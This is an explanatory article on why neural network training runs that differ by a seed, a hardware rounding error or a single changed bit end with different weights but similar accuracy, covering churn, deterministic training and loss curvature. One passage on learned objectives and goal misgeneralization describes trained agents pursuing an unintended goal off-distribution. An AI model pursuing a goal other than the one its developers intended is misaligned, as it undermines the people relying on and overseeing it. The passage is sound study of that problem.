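# Sensitivity to tiny changes in neural network training: diverging weights, similar behavior

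## What does it mean for two training runs to differ?

A neural network is a program whose behavior depends on a long list of adjustable numbers, called weights, rather than on rules a programmer wrote. Training automatically sets the weights from examples. Training the same network twice on the same data usually produces different weights. Even a difference of one rounding error in a single starting weight can be enough to make the runs diverge. Yet the two trained networks often score nearly the same on a test.

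The combination of diverging weights and similar behavior matters to anyone who relies on trained networks. A hospital that retrains a model for detecting disease wants to know whether the new version will give the same patients the same diagnosis. A company that trains an AI system to refuse dangerous requests wants to know whether its method works or whether it got lucky with one run. Answering either question requires terms for the ways two networks can be "the same".

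### How training sets the weights

A network consists of simple processing units, or neurons, arranged in successive layers. Each weight is the strength of one connection between neurons (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). For example, a classifier might sort photographs into ten classes such as cat, ship and truck. The first layer receives the photograph's pixels, each layer transforms the numbers it receives, and the last layer outputs a probability for each class. The network's answer is the class with the highest probability.

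The loss measures how bad a network's answers are during training. For classifiers, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct class. If a network gives "ship" a probability of 0.9 on a photograph of a ship, the loss on that photograph is about 0.1; if it gives 0.1, the loss is about 2.3. The training loss is the average over the training examples. Accuracy is the share of images on which the network's top answer is right. It is coarser than the loss because the probabilities can shift a good deal without changing any top answer.

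For every weight, the training program computes how steeply the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. These slopes together make up the gradient. Gradient descent then moves every weight a little way against its slope:

new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

In symbols this is w(t+1) = w(t) − η∇ℓ(w(t)), essentially as given in *Demystifying Parallel and Distributed Deep Learning* (2018). The learning rate η sets the size of the step. With a learning rate of 0.01, a weight of 0.50 whose slope is 2 becomes 0.48. More elaborate rules, such as Adam, also use a running record of past gradients to scale the step for each weight separately.

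Computing the gradient over all the training data at every step would be slow, so the program estimates it from a small random sample, called a batch. This random sampling makes the method *stochastic* gradient descent, or SGD. With 50,000 training images and batches of 500, one pass through the data (an epoch) takes 100 steps, and a run of 200 epochs takes 20,000. Each step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so an early difference between two runs affects every later step. The sequence of weight values over a whole run is called its trajectory.

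The learning rate rarely stays constant during training. Many runs begin with a warm-up, a period of smaller steps. *Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD* (2017) distinguishes a constant warm-up, which holds the rate low for a few epochs and then jumps to the target, from a gradual one, which avoids the jump by raising the rate by an equal amount at every step. After the warm-up, the rate usually falls as training continues.

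Several parts of a run are random by design. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, list the random starting weights, the shuffling of the training data, and data augmentation, which randomly alters the examples, for instance by flipping photographs left to right. The random numbers come from a generator that produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, called the seed. Each source of randomness can have its own seed, so an experimenter can vary the order of the data while keeping the starting weights fixed. Two runs with identical seeds often still differ, because rounding errors depend on the order in which a processor finishes parallel operations. This effect is called hardware nondeterminism. Researchers can also introduce a difference on purpose by making a small change to the weights, called a perturbation,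 and observing its effect.

Large language models are trained in stages. Pretraining adjusts the weights so that the network predicts the next word across an enormous body of text. The resulting base model is not yet an assistant, and it might continue a question with another question because questions often follow questions in its training text (*Who Put the I in AI?*, 2026). Fine-tuning resumes training from the pretrained weights on a smaller, more specific dataset. Post-training is the broader term for turning a base model into an assistant, usually by fine-tuning on sample dialogues and then using reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalizes undesirable ones. The boundaries between stages are partly convention. *Report of the 1st Workshop on Generative AI and Law* (2023) notes that when training has three stages, calling the first two pretraining and the last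 one fine-tuning "is simply a choice". Each stage starts from the weights the previous one produced, so two assistants can differ because their pretraining differed, or because they came from separate post-training runs on the same base model.

### Three levels of comparison

Suppose an engineer trains the image classifier twice, with the same data and settings but different seeds, and names the results A and B. Each classifies 90% of the test photographs correctly. How alike they are depends on whether we compare their weights, their outputs on inputs like the training data, or their outputs on off-distribution inputs, which differ in kind from the training data.

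The most literal comparison measures the distance between the two networks' lists of weights. If the lists are identical, and the same hardware runs both networks in the same way, the outputs are identical too. Otherwise, distance is a poor guide to behavior. Two networks can be far apart and compute exactly the same thing, because the order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary. Swapping two neurons along with all their connections changes the list of weights but none of the outputs. The number of possible orderings of a 512-neuron layer has more than a thousand digits. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) note in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of ways to compare networks, that most measures of internal similarity ignore the order of the neurons. Two networks with almost the same weights can also behave differently. If one gives a photograph a probability of 0.501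 for cat and 0.499 for dog, the other may well answer "dog".

Researchers usually evaluate outputs on familiar kinds of input with a held-out test set, which consists of photographs drawn at random from the same collection as the training data but not used in training. The score estimates the network's average performance on future data from the same source. It doesn't show how the network will do on any single photograph, so A and B can both score 90% and still disagree on many images.

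Off-distribution tests use inputs from a different source than the training data. An evaluator may add noise to the photographs, use another camera, or collect pictures by a different procedure. Suppose nearly every ship in the training photographs sat on open water. A might recognize ships by the shape of the hull, and B by the wide expanse of blue. Both networks would label the ships in the test set correctly, and they might even agree on every image. But shown a ship in dry dock, A would still answer "ship" and B would answer something else. Klabunde and colleagues warn more generally that high similarity on one set of inputs may only reflect that those inputs were easy, and that inputs from outside the training distribution tend to bring out differences.

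*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training pipeline underspecified if it could return many different predictors with equivalent held-out performance. The paper compares this to a system of equations with more unknowns than equations, which has many solutions and no reason to prefer any one of them.

Even a model with only two weights can reach zero loss at different weights, depending on where training starts. Suppose the model predicts a number from two measurements, x₁ and x₂, by computing w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and the correct answer is always x₁. In the training data, the two measurements are always equal, so the data constrain only the sum of the weights, and every pair with w₁ + w₂ = 1 has zero loss. Gradient descent ends at one of these pairs. Because x₁ equals x₂, the loss has the same slope for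 both weights, so each step changes both by the same amount and their difference stays constant. A run that starts at (0.6, −0.1) ends at (0.85, 0.15), and a run that starts at (0.1, 0.4) ends at (0.35, 0.65).

The two trained models give identical answers whenever the measurements are equal. Set x₁ to 10 and x₂ to 0, where the correct answer is 10, and they answer 8.5 and 3.5. The seed made that difference, by choosing the starting weights, and no held-out test drawn from the training source could have detected it. (In so simple a model, though, two starting points that are very close lead to end points that are equally close. Nothing amplifies the difference.)

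### Disagreement and accuracy

One way to compare two networks is to subtract one's accuracy from the other's. Another is to measure their disagreement, which engineers also call churn. This is the share of inputs on which the two networks give different answers. The two measures can be far apart, even on a test set of ten images.

| Image | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
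| Correct class | cat | ship | dog | frog | truck | deer | horse | plane | bird | car |
| Network A | cat | ship | **cat** | frog | truck | deer | horse | plane | bird | car |
| Network B | cat | ship | dog | frog | truck | deer | **deer** | plane | bird | car |

Networks A and B each misclassify one of ten images, so both have 90% accuracy. A is wrong on image 3 and B on image 7, so they disagree on 20% of the images. A third network, C, is also wrong only on image 3, but it answers "horse" where A answers "cat", so A and C disagree on 10%. If C had also answered "cat", they would agree on every image. Two networks with 90% accuracy can therefore disagree on 20%, 10% or none of these images.

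Accuracy limits how much two networks can disagree. When they give different answers, at least one must be wrong, so their disagreement rate cannot exceed the sum of their error rates. Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021) prove this in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* and conclude that in general one cannot infer churn, the rate of such disagreement, from test accuracy. Disagreement also has a lower limit, the difference in accuracy. If one network is right on 90% of images and another on 88%, they must disagree on at least 2%, since the first is right on at least that many images that the second gets wrong. Equal accuracy guarantees only that disagreement does not exceed the upper limit.

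If A and B each misclassify 1,000 photographs in a test set of 10,000, they can disagree on anywhere from 0 to 20% of the test set. If their errors fell on random photographs, independently of each other, exactly one network would be wrong on 18% of the photographs (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), and both would be wrong on another 1%, sometimes with different answers. Disagreement well below 18% would mean that the two networks tend to fail on the same photographs.

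These limits also make raw disagreement figures hard to compare across pairs of networks. A disagreement of 8% is moderate for two classifiers that are each 90% accurate, but for two at 96% it is the maximum, reached only if they never misclassify the same image. Klabunde and colleagues describe corrections for this. One divides the disagreement by the error rate of one of the networks. Another rescales the disagreement so that its lowest possible value is 0 and its highest is 1, which gives 0.4 for the first pair and 1 for the second.

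Disagreement also has a practical advantage over accuracy because it requires no correct answers. An evaluator can measure it on unlabeled photographs, or by checking whether two versions of a language model refuse the same prompts. But it ignores how confident the networks were. With two classes, a shift in the top class's probability from 0.501 to 0.499 counts as a full disagreement, while a fall from 0.99 to 0.55 doesn't count at all. Researchers who care about such changes compare the probabilities directly.

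### Path dependence and learned objectives

Path dependence is the degree to which a finished model's behavior depends on the details of its training process, such as the seed, the order of the data or a small change in the settings. The lower it is, the more alike the models from repeated runs behave. A claim about path dependence has to specify the inputs, because the two-weight model, for example, has none on inputs whose two measurements are equal and a good deal on inputs whose measurements differ. Researchers disagree about how strong path dependence is in the training of large models and whether strong path dependence would be good or bad.

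A learned objective is the goal that a trained system actually pursues, which may differ from the goal it was trained on. Many networks, though, don't pursue goals in any interesting sense. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap, which its designer optimized to keep water in but which doesn't optimize anything itself. They say much the same of image classifiers in general. They reserve the term mesa-objective for the criterion a network uses when it internally searches possible outputs or plans for ones that score well. This criterion need not match the one used in training. The behavioral objective is a looser notion, the goal that the system appears to pursue, judging by its behavior. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) also gives a definition that makes no claim about internal search.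 It applies when a model in a new setting has the capabilities that the intended goal requires but behaves consistently with some other goal.

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the problem with an agent that learns to navigate mazes. The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching a door, and every door in training is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" therefore earn the same reward in every training maze, so the reward does not favor either goal. Suppose two runs with different seeds produce two agents, one with each goal. On mazes like those in training, both always walk to the red door, so their disagreement is zero. Their weights differ, but so would the weights of two agents with the same goal, and neither agent's goal can be read directly from its weights. The agents behave differently in a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, where one goes to a door and the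 other to a red object.

This is why a learned objective is visible mainly in off-distribution behavior. The two goals can also lead to different behavior on the training data, especially early in training, before the reward has ruled out the goals that fail there. Off-distribution behavior is evidence of the objective only if it is competent. If an agent bumps into walls in the new maze, we learn only that its skills did not carry over. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a more informative case, in which an agent still avoids obstacles easily but navigates to the wrong place.

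## How can one changed bit, or the hardware alone, produce a different network?

Two runs with identical seeds can produce different networks because processors round their arithmetic. Training programs store most numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits plus an exponent, much like scientific notation. The standard 32-bit format keeps about seven decimal digits. When the exact result of an addition needs more, the processor rounds it, so the rounding error in a longer sum depends on the order in which the numbers are added.

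### Why the order of additions matters

Rounding can make a sum depend on the order of addition. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1000, 4 and 4, whose exact sum is 1008. If it adds 1000 and 4 first, it gets 1004, which rounds to 1000. Adding the second 4 gives 1004 again, which again rounds to 1000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1000 + 8 = 1008 rounds to 1010.

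Longer sums have more possible answers, depending on the order of addition. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals, all within 10⁻¹⁶ of the exact total, zero.

Training consists largely of sums. Each neuron adds up many products, and the gradient for each weight is an average over the examples in a batch. The graphics processing units (GPUs) that do this work split a long sum among many threads running at the same time, then combine the partial totals. One way to combine them is the "atomic add", in which each core adds its share to a common total as soon as it finishes. The hardware counts every share, but in the order the cores finish, which can change from run to run. Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Randomness in Neural Network Training*, trace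 the randomness that hardware and software add to training back to this changing order of addition.

Thread timing is only part of the explanation. When the Thinking Machines researchers multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on one GPU, every result matched to the last bit. Most modern GPU routines avoid atomic adds and combine their partial sums in a fixed pattern, and computing a language model's output normally involves no atomic adds. Computing its gradient can involve them, and the researchers single out as an exception the backward pass of FlashAttention, a widely used routine for the part of a language model that relates words to one another. A trained model can therefore give repeatable outputs on hardware where its training was not repeatable.

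The fixed pattern can also change. Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core*, explain that a GPU adds numbers in stages, first within each thread, then across a group of threads, then across groups. The order therefore depends on the number of threads and how much data each one handles, which programmers and automatic tuning tools choose for speed. Two versions of one routine can return different last digits, even if each gives the same result on every run. A GPU driver update can also change the digits while the program stays the same.

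### Which randomness a seed controls

Seeds control the deliberate randomness in training, which comes from the starting weights, the order of the data, data augmentation, and dropout (switching off random neurons).

Hardware nondeterminism has no seed that an engineer can set to reproduce the same sequence of rounding errors. Summers and Dinneen worked with cuDNN, a library of neural-network operations from the chip maker NVIDIA, which normally runs nondeterministically because that is faster. An engineer can switch this behavior off, but doing so reduces speed by roughly 15%. The errors are small; in one test, they changed a single operation's output by 0.003%.

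### Varying one source at a time

In 2021, Summers and Dinneen measured each source of variation between training runs separately. Most practitioners at the time attributed the variation mainly to the random starting weights. They trained ResNet-14, a 14-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. To isolate a source controlled by a seed, they gave that seed 100 different values, fixed all the other seeds and kept cuDNN in its deterministic mode. To isolate cuDNN, they fixed every seed and let the library run nondeterministically. They trained 100 networks in each of seven settings, and the 700 networks had an average accuracy of about 90%.

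The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy over the 100 runs, the average disagreement between two networks from the same setting, and the accuracy gained by averaging their predictions.

| What varied | Accuracy spread (points) | Disagreement | Gain from averaging two (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 0.23 | 10.7% | 1.82 |
| Data order | 0.25 | 10.6% | 1.81 |
| Data augmentation | 0.23 | 10.7% | 1.83 |
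| cuDNN | 0.22 | 10.5% | 1.76 |
| Data order and cuDNN | 0.21 | 10.6% | 1.80 |
| Data order, augmentation and cuDNN | 0.22 | 10.7% | 1.84 |
| All sources | 0.26 | 10.7% | 1.82 |

The rows are nearly identical. Hardware nondeterminism alone, with the same starting weights and the same images in the same order, made networks differ about as much as new starting weights did. The spreads are uncertain by 0.01 to 0.02 points, so even the gap between 0.21 and 0.26 means little.

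Also, once one source has acted, the others add almost nothing to the spread. If four independent sources each contributed a spread of 0.23 points, together they should give about 0.46, but the measured spread is 0.26.

A spread of 0.23 points amounts to 23 of the 10,000 test photographs, but two networks from the same setting give different answers on about 1,060, or 10.6%. Independent errors would produce disagreement on 18% or more, so the networks tend to fail on the same photographs.

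The networks differ in quality even less than this small spread in accuracy suggests. Keller Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, estimated how much the error rate would vary between runs if the test covered every photograph of the same kind instead of a fixed sample. For standard training on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the spread was about 0.03 percentage points. Most of the variation in test scores comes from which test photographs each network happens to get wrong.

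### Changing a single bit

Summers and Dinneen then looked for the smallest change that would produce the same variation. They trained a ResNet-14 deterministically, then repeated the run after moving one randomly chosen weight in the first layer to the next value that the 32-bit format can represent. Such a step might change −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313.

The gap between the two networks' accuracies grew from 0.18 points after one epoch (25.74% and 25.56%) to 2.33 points after two (33.45% and 31.12%) and 10.42 points after three (41.27% and 30.85%). By the end of training it had almost closed, with the altered network at 90.12% and the original at 90.0%. Their test losses were 0.343 and 0.352.

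The 10-point gap comes from one pair of runs at a stage when accuracy was climbing fast, so two runs slightly out of step could look far apart for a while. Better evidence comes from 100 further runs, each with a different randomly chosen weight moved up or down by one bit. Their accuracy spread was 0.21 points, their average disagreement was 10.6%, and averaging two of them gained 1.82 points. These figures are similar to those in the table above, so changing the tenth decimal place of one weight had about the same effect on the final network as choosing new random values for all the starting weights.

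This explains why the rows are nearly identical. Any change to the weights, however small, leads to at least as much variation as changing one bit. A larger change adds little more, because the training process itself produces most of the difference.

Sun, Lao and colleagues (2022), in *Surprising Instabilities in Training Deep Networks and a Theoretical Analysis*, got a similar result with a different method. At each step they replaced the usual update, learning rate times gradient, with (learning rate ÷ k) × (k × gradient), where k is an odd whole number. The two k's cancel in exact arithmetic but may not when results are rounded. With three significant digits, a learning rate of 0.1, a gradient of 1 and k = 3, the update is 0.0333 × 3 = 0.0999 instead of 0.1. The real perturbation changes only the last bit, yet with every seed fixed it made test accuracy vary at least as much as the ordinary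 randomness of training does. The experiments also showed that the choice of learning rate can eliminate the divergence, which is a clue to why training amplifies tiny differences.

### Where one bit changes nothing

As a control, Summers and Dinneen used a linear model, for which the large effect of a tiny change should vanish. The model has no hidden layer and computes each class's score as a weighted sum of the pixels. Its loss is convex, or shaped like a single bowl, so training with a suitable learning rate always heads for the same lowest value.

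Changing one bit in this model did not alter any test predictions in any run. The spread in test loss was about 10⁻⁷, and the altered model stayed close to the original throughout training. Hardware noise therefore cannot explain the ResNet-14 figures, since under the same procedure it would have affected these runs too.

In the linear model, larger disturbances caused more disagreement. One changed bit led to none, new starting weights to 0.5%, and all sources together to 5.5%. The sources have similar effects only in networks that amplify small differences, and one hidden layer is enough to amplify them. With a fully connected hidden layer, in which every unit receives every input, two networks that started one bit apart disagreed on 23.4% of the test photographs.

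The next table compares the one-bit runs with runs in which every source varied. ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs, MNIST is a set of handwritten digits, and Penn Treebank is a body of English text. The Penn Treebank network is a small recurrent language model that predicts the next word. Its spread is in perplexity, which measures how uncertain the model is about that word. Lower perplexity is better, and this model's was about 75.

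| Task and network | Disagreement, one bit | Disagreement, all sources | Spread, one bit | Spread, all sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, linear model | 0.0% | 5.5% | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| CIFAR-10, one fully connected hidden layer | 23.4% | 24.9% | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| CIFAR-10, one convolutional hidden layer | 6.4% | 12.7% | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-14 | 10.6% | 10.7% | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 4.7% | 4.8% | 0.13 | 0.18 |
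| MNIST, small network | 0.30% | 0.56% | 0.035 | 0.046 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 20.6% | 20.7% | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Penn Treebank, recurrent network | 17.7% | 17.4% | 0.19 | 0.18 |

Changing one bit has as much effect as all the sources combined in the deeper classifiers and in the language model. It has about half their effect in the network with a single convolutional hidden layer (whose units each take input from a small patch of the image) and in the digit classifier, which is right more than 99% of the time. Summers and Dinneen suspect that a network's instability depends on how its design and capacity interact with overfitting, but they did not test this.

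Runs of more accurate networks disagree less, mostly because they make fewer errors. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 classifies 94.9% of the photographs correctly and its runs disagree on 4.8%, slightly less than its error rate, while ResNet-14 is right on 90% and its runs disagree on 10.7%, slightly more than its error rate. ResNet-18 is right on 71.9% of ImageNet, and its runs disagree there at about three quarters of its error rate.

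No change to the training settings reduced the variation without also lowering accuracy. Summers and Dinneen varied the length of training from 50 to 2,000 epochs, the maximum learning rate from 0.10 to 0.40, and momentum (which carries earlier steps over into later ones) from 0 to 0.999. They also replaced SGD with Adam and capped the size of the gradients. Networks from the longest runs disagreed with each other slightly more than those from the standard runs.

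### Hardware noise on its own

Zhuang and colleagues studied how much of the variation comes from the chips and software libraries used for training. They trained networks under four conditions: with all randomness, with only the deliberate randomness, with only hardware nondeterminism, and with neither. Most results are averages over ten networks, or five on ImageNet, and the experiments covered several GPU models.

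Overall accuracy barely depended on the source of randomness. On ImageNet, a 50-layer ResNet averaged 76.60% with only hardware nondeterminism, 76.61% with only deliberate randomness and 76.58% with both. But the trained networks differed in their predictions and weights. Hardware nondeterminism alone caused less disagreement than deliberate randomness, though it was still substantial.

That is a milder result than that of Summers and Dinneen, who found the two nearly equal. The experiments differed in networks, software and training schedules, and neither group explains the gap. Hardware noise may start out so small that, in some setups, training does not have time to amplify it fully. The half-strength one-bit cases in the table above fit this explanation.

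Accuracy on individual classes varied considerably more between runs than overall accuracy did. On a set of celebrity portraits, results varied most between runs for men and for older people, the groups with the fewest positive examples of the attribute that the network was learning to detect. The positive examples included 1,387 men and 22,880 women. For the hospital that retrains its diagnostic model, a stable overall score could hide unstable results for a small group of patients.

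Zhuang and colleagues conclude that removing nondeterminism is worthwhile only if engineers remove it at every level. Controlling only the seeds or only the hardware leaves much of the variation in place. Hardware nondeterminism is easy to remove on some chips, such as Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), which are designed to compute deterministically.

### What deterministic training buys and costs

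In deterministic training, an engineer fixes every seed and forces every operation to add its numbers in the same order each time, so two runs on the same machine end with bit-for-bit identical weights. This is useful for debugging, since any difference between two runs must come from whatever the engineer changed. Summers and Dinneen needed deterministic training in their one-bit experiment to attribute the divergence to the changed bit.

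PyTorch, a widely used training framework, has a deterministic mode, but Yang and colleagues point out that its guarantee covers only one release on one platform, and that it raises an error for operations that have no deterministic version. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) distinguish determinism from reproducibility, which engineers often conflate. Determinism means that the same machine returns the same result every time, while reproducibility, the stronger property, means that different machines return the same result down to the last bit.

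Order of addition is not the only obstacle to reproducibility. Some hardware computes a × b + c in one operation and rounds once, while other hardware rounds after multiplying and again after adding. With three significant digits, 1.01 × 1.01 − 1.02 comes to 0.0001 the first way and 0 the second, because the second rounds the product from 1.0201 to 1.02 before subtracting. Apple's GPUs treat extremely small numbers as zero, while NVIDIA's keep them by default. The same seed also produces different random numbers on different chips.

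Donaghy and colleagues, at the company Gensyn, removed all of these differences for one language model. They used RepOps, a library that re-implements operations with one fixed order of addition and one rounding convention for all supported hardware (described in *Verde*; Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025). They also made the random numbers and the order of the training text independent of the number and type of chips, so a run could move to a cluster of a different size without changing its result.

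Gensyn's model, Open-1B, has 1.6 billion weights and learned from 400 billion tokens (words or fragments of words) over 29.5 days on six machines of eight GPUs each. Gensyn published the training data, the weights at every hundredth step, and a digital fingerprint of the run's state at every step. An auditor with an ordinary computer can repeat any single step and check that the fingerprint matches. No one could feasibly repeat all 80,957 steps on one computer, so the scheme depends on many auditors each checking a few. The check can show that the developers used the data and recipe they declared and added nothing else.

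This training is slow. With 8-bit arithmetic, which the team chose partly to save time, an optimized PyTorch version of the same training ran 5.2 times as fast on six machines and 6.8 times as fast on one. With 16-bit arithmetic, the PyTorch version ran about 12 times as fast on one machine. Partly because of this slowdown, Open-1B saw about a tenth as much text as OLMo 2 1B, a comparable open model, and it scores lower on benchmarks.

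Ensuring repeatability on one type of hardware slows computation less, though estimates vary widely. Summers and Dinneen put the slowdown at roughly 15% for cuDNN, whereas Zhuang and colleagues measured overheads of up to 746%, depending on the network and the GPU. More recent engineering suggests that much of this slowdown is avoidable. Yang and colleagues note that adding numbers in a balanced tree, first in pairs, then in pairs of those sums, and so on, fixes the order without giving up any parallelism in theory. They built this into a GPU compiler and rearranged the data to suit it, which brought 19 of 27 test routines to within 10% of the speed of the unconstrained versions. They also describe the training system of DeepSeek-V4, a large language model, as deterministic from end to end. Instead of the atomic adds used in other systems, it gives each core its own running total and then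 sums these totals in a fixed order.

### When the weights are identical

Rounding can change a network's answers even when the weights are identical. Researchers at Thinking Machines sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to the language model Qwen3-235B, with the model always choosing its most probable next token. They got 80 different responses. All 1,000 matched for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 continued by saying that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 said "New York City".

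The cause was the batch size, the number of requests the server processed together. Batch size depends on how many people are using the service, and it changes the order of additions. With routines that keep the order the same for any batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the standard software took 26 seconds, a first deterministic version 55, and an improved one 42.

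*Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) extended this kind of fix across hardware, but only for a model's linear layers. Their outputs were bit-identical on three generations of NVIDIA GPU.

Differences in test setup complicate any comparison of two training runs. Yang and colleagues cite measurements on a model with 7 billion weights in which batch size and the number and type of GPUs shifted accuracy by up to nine percentage points. An evaluator who tests two networks under different conditions may be measuring the effect of the setup, so repeatable inference is useful even if training stays nondeterministic.

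### The same single sample

Deterministic training makes reruns identical, but it doesn't make training any less sensitive to small changes. The network is still one of many that the recipe could have produced, and any change to the computation produces a different one. For example, adding a single photograph to the training data changes the batch it lands in and every step after that.

Suppose a team trains one ResNet-14 with its usual recipe and one with a new recipe, both deterministically with the seed set to 1, and the new one scores 0.3 points higher. If each recipe has a spread of 0.23 points, the difference between one run of each has a spread of about 0.33 points (0.23 × √2) even when the recipes are equally good, so a lead of 0.3 could easily be luck. Rerunning both programs would reproduce the lead to the last digit and add no evidence. To detect a true improvement of 0.1 points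 with reasonable confidence (a lead of two standard errors), the team would need more than 40 runs of each recipe, all with different seeds.

Likewise, an audit like Open-1B's can show exactly how one set of weights was produced, but to learn how a training recipe usually turns out, someone has to run it with different seeds.

### Averaging the differences away

No training setting that Summers and Dinneen tried reduced the variation, so they turned to methods that average over it. The simplest is an ensemble, which classifies a photograph by averaging the predictions of several networks. The average is often right about a photograph that one network narrowly misclassifies, which is why averaging two ResNet-14s raised accuracy by 1.8 points. But an ensemble of ten networks requires ten training runs.

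Two methods avoid extra training. A snapshot ensemble uses a learning rate that falls to zero and jumps back up several times during a single run. Summers and Dinneen used five such cycles of 100 epochs, saved the network at the end of each, and averaged the five networks' predictions. Test-time augmentation gives one network several versions of the same photograph, mirrored or slightly shifted, and averages its predictions. The last column below shows the reduction in variation compared with a single network, averaged over five measures.

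| Method | Training cost | Accuracy spread (points) | Disagreement | Average reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 1× | 0.26 | 10.7% | – |
| Ensemble of 2 | 2× | 0.19 | 6.9% | 39% |
| Ensemble of 5 | 5× | 0.12 | 4.1% | 67% |
| Ensemble of 20 | 20× | 0.11 | 2.0% | 81% |
| Snapshot ensemble | 1× | 0.19 | 6.1% | 48% |
| Mirroring and shifting | 1× | 0.19 | 6.9% | 37% |
| Snapshots, mirroring and shifting | 1× | 0.16 | 4.6% | 61% |

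The combined method's 61% reduction is an average over five measures that fell by different amounts. The accuracy spread fell by only 38%, the spread in test loss by 54% and disagreement by 57%. The other two measures, the mismatch between two networks' full sets of predictions and the gain from averaging them, fell by nearly 80%. The method also moves computation from training to use. With five snapshots and 162 versions of each photograph, one answer can take 810 passes through a network.

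The benefits did not carry over to every dataset. On ImageNet, the combined method cut disagreement from 20.7% to 13.1% but barely changed the spread in accuracy. The snapshot ensemble did not help on MNIST. On Penn Treebank, it reduced disagreement from 17.4% to 13.7%, but the spread in perplexity did not improve, and the ensembles predicted the text slightly worse on average than ordinary networks.

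## Why does training amplify tiny differences, and is that chaos?

Rounding can create a one-bit difference, but it doesn't explain why that difference grows. Moving one weight of a ResNet-14 by 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ changed about a tenth of its test answers, while the same kind of change to a linear model changed none. Whether the difference grows depends on how the loss curves around the weights and on the size of the training steps.

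### How a gap grows or shrinks

Suppose a network has a single weight, and two runs hold it at w and w + d, where the gap d is tiny. If the loss had the same slope at both points, both weights would move by the same amount and the gap would stay the same. But the loss is curved, so the slopes differ slightly. The curvature λ is the rate at which the slope changes as the weight changes, so the two slopes differ by λd, and one step of gradient descent with learning rate η gives

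new gap = (1 − ηλ) × old gap

With many weights, the gap is a list of numbers and the curvature is a matrix, the Hessian H. Its entry for two weights records how the slope for one changes when the other moves. The rule becomes d(t+1) = (I − ηH)d(t), where I is the matrix that leaves every list unchanged. *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş et al., 2025) derives this form for training runs that differ by a small perturbation. Along certain directions, called the eigenvectors of H, the Hessian acts like a single curvature λ, so each step multiplies the part of the gap in that direction by 1 − ηλ. The largest of these curvatures is called the sharpness.

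| Learning rate × curvature | Factor per step | What happens to the gap |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 1.1 | grows by 10% |
| 0 | 1 | stays the same |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | halves |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | halves and changes sign |
| 2.1 | −1.1 | grows by 10% and changes sign |

The gap between the two runs' weights grows when the curvature of the loss is negative or greater than 2/η, where η is the learning rate. Negative curvature means the loss bends downward, as it does on a ridge. Above 2/η, the valley is so narrow that each step overshoots the bottom and lands higher on the far side.

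At ηλ = 2.1, a gap grows in size by a factor of 1.1 per step. A gap of 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ therefore reaches size 1 in about 225 steps if nothing limits its growth, because 1.1²²⁵ is about 2 × 10⁹. That is just over two epochs at 100 steps per epoch. A gap that starts 1,000 times larger reaches size 1 only 72 steps sooner. This is why changing one bit can have nearly the same effect as using a new set of starting weights.

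The linear model has no ridges, and a suitable learning rate keeps ηλ below 2 in every direction, so no gap can grow. In the two-weight model described earlier, the difference between the weights lay along a direction with zero curvature, so each step preserved it exactly.

The rule is approximate and holds only while the gap is small enough for both runs to have about the same curvature. The Hessian also changes from step to step, so a direction that stretches the gap now may shrink it later. Kwok and colleagues therefore derive only an upper limit on the gap, which grows exponentially if some factor exceeds 1 in absolute value. The actual gap reaches that limit only if it keeps pointing in the direction of fastest growth.

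### Ridges between valleys

A loss with a single weight can show how a ridge separates two runs. *Leveraging chaotic transients in the training of artificial neural networks* (Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa, 2025) uses the loss w⁴/4 − w²/2, which has valleys at w = −1 and w = 1 and a ridge between them at 0. Its curvature is 3w² − 1, which is −1 at the ridge and 2 at each valley floor. With a learning rate of 0.1, a small gap between two runs grows by about 10% per step near the ridge and shrinks by about 20% per step near either valley floor.

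If one run starts at 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ and the other at −2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, then after roughly 250 steps one is close to 1 and the other close to −1, and they stay there. Two runs that start at 0.1 and 0.1 + 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ end at the same point, because both start on the same side of the hump. So a tiny initial difference can permanently separate two runs even when both settle down smoothly, but in this example that happens only if they start close to the top of the hump.

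Lowering the learning rate can show whether ridges or overshooting dominates, because it affects them differently. At a rate of 0.01, the gap near the hump grows by only 1% per step, but the run needs about ten times as many steps to get off the hump, so the total growth is about the same. Overshooting stops once the learning rate falls below 2/λ.

### The edge of stability

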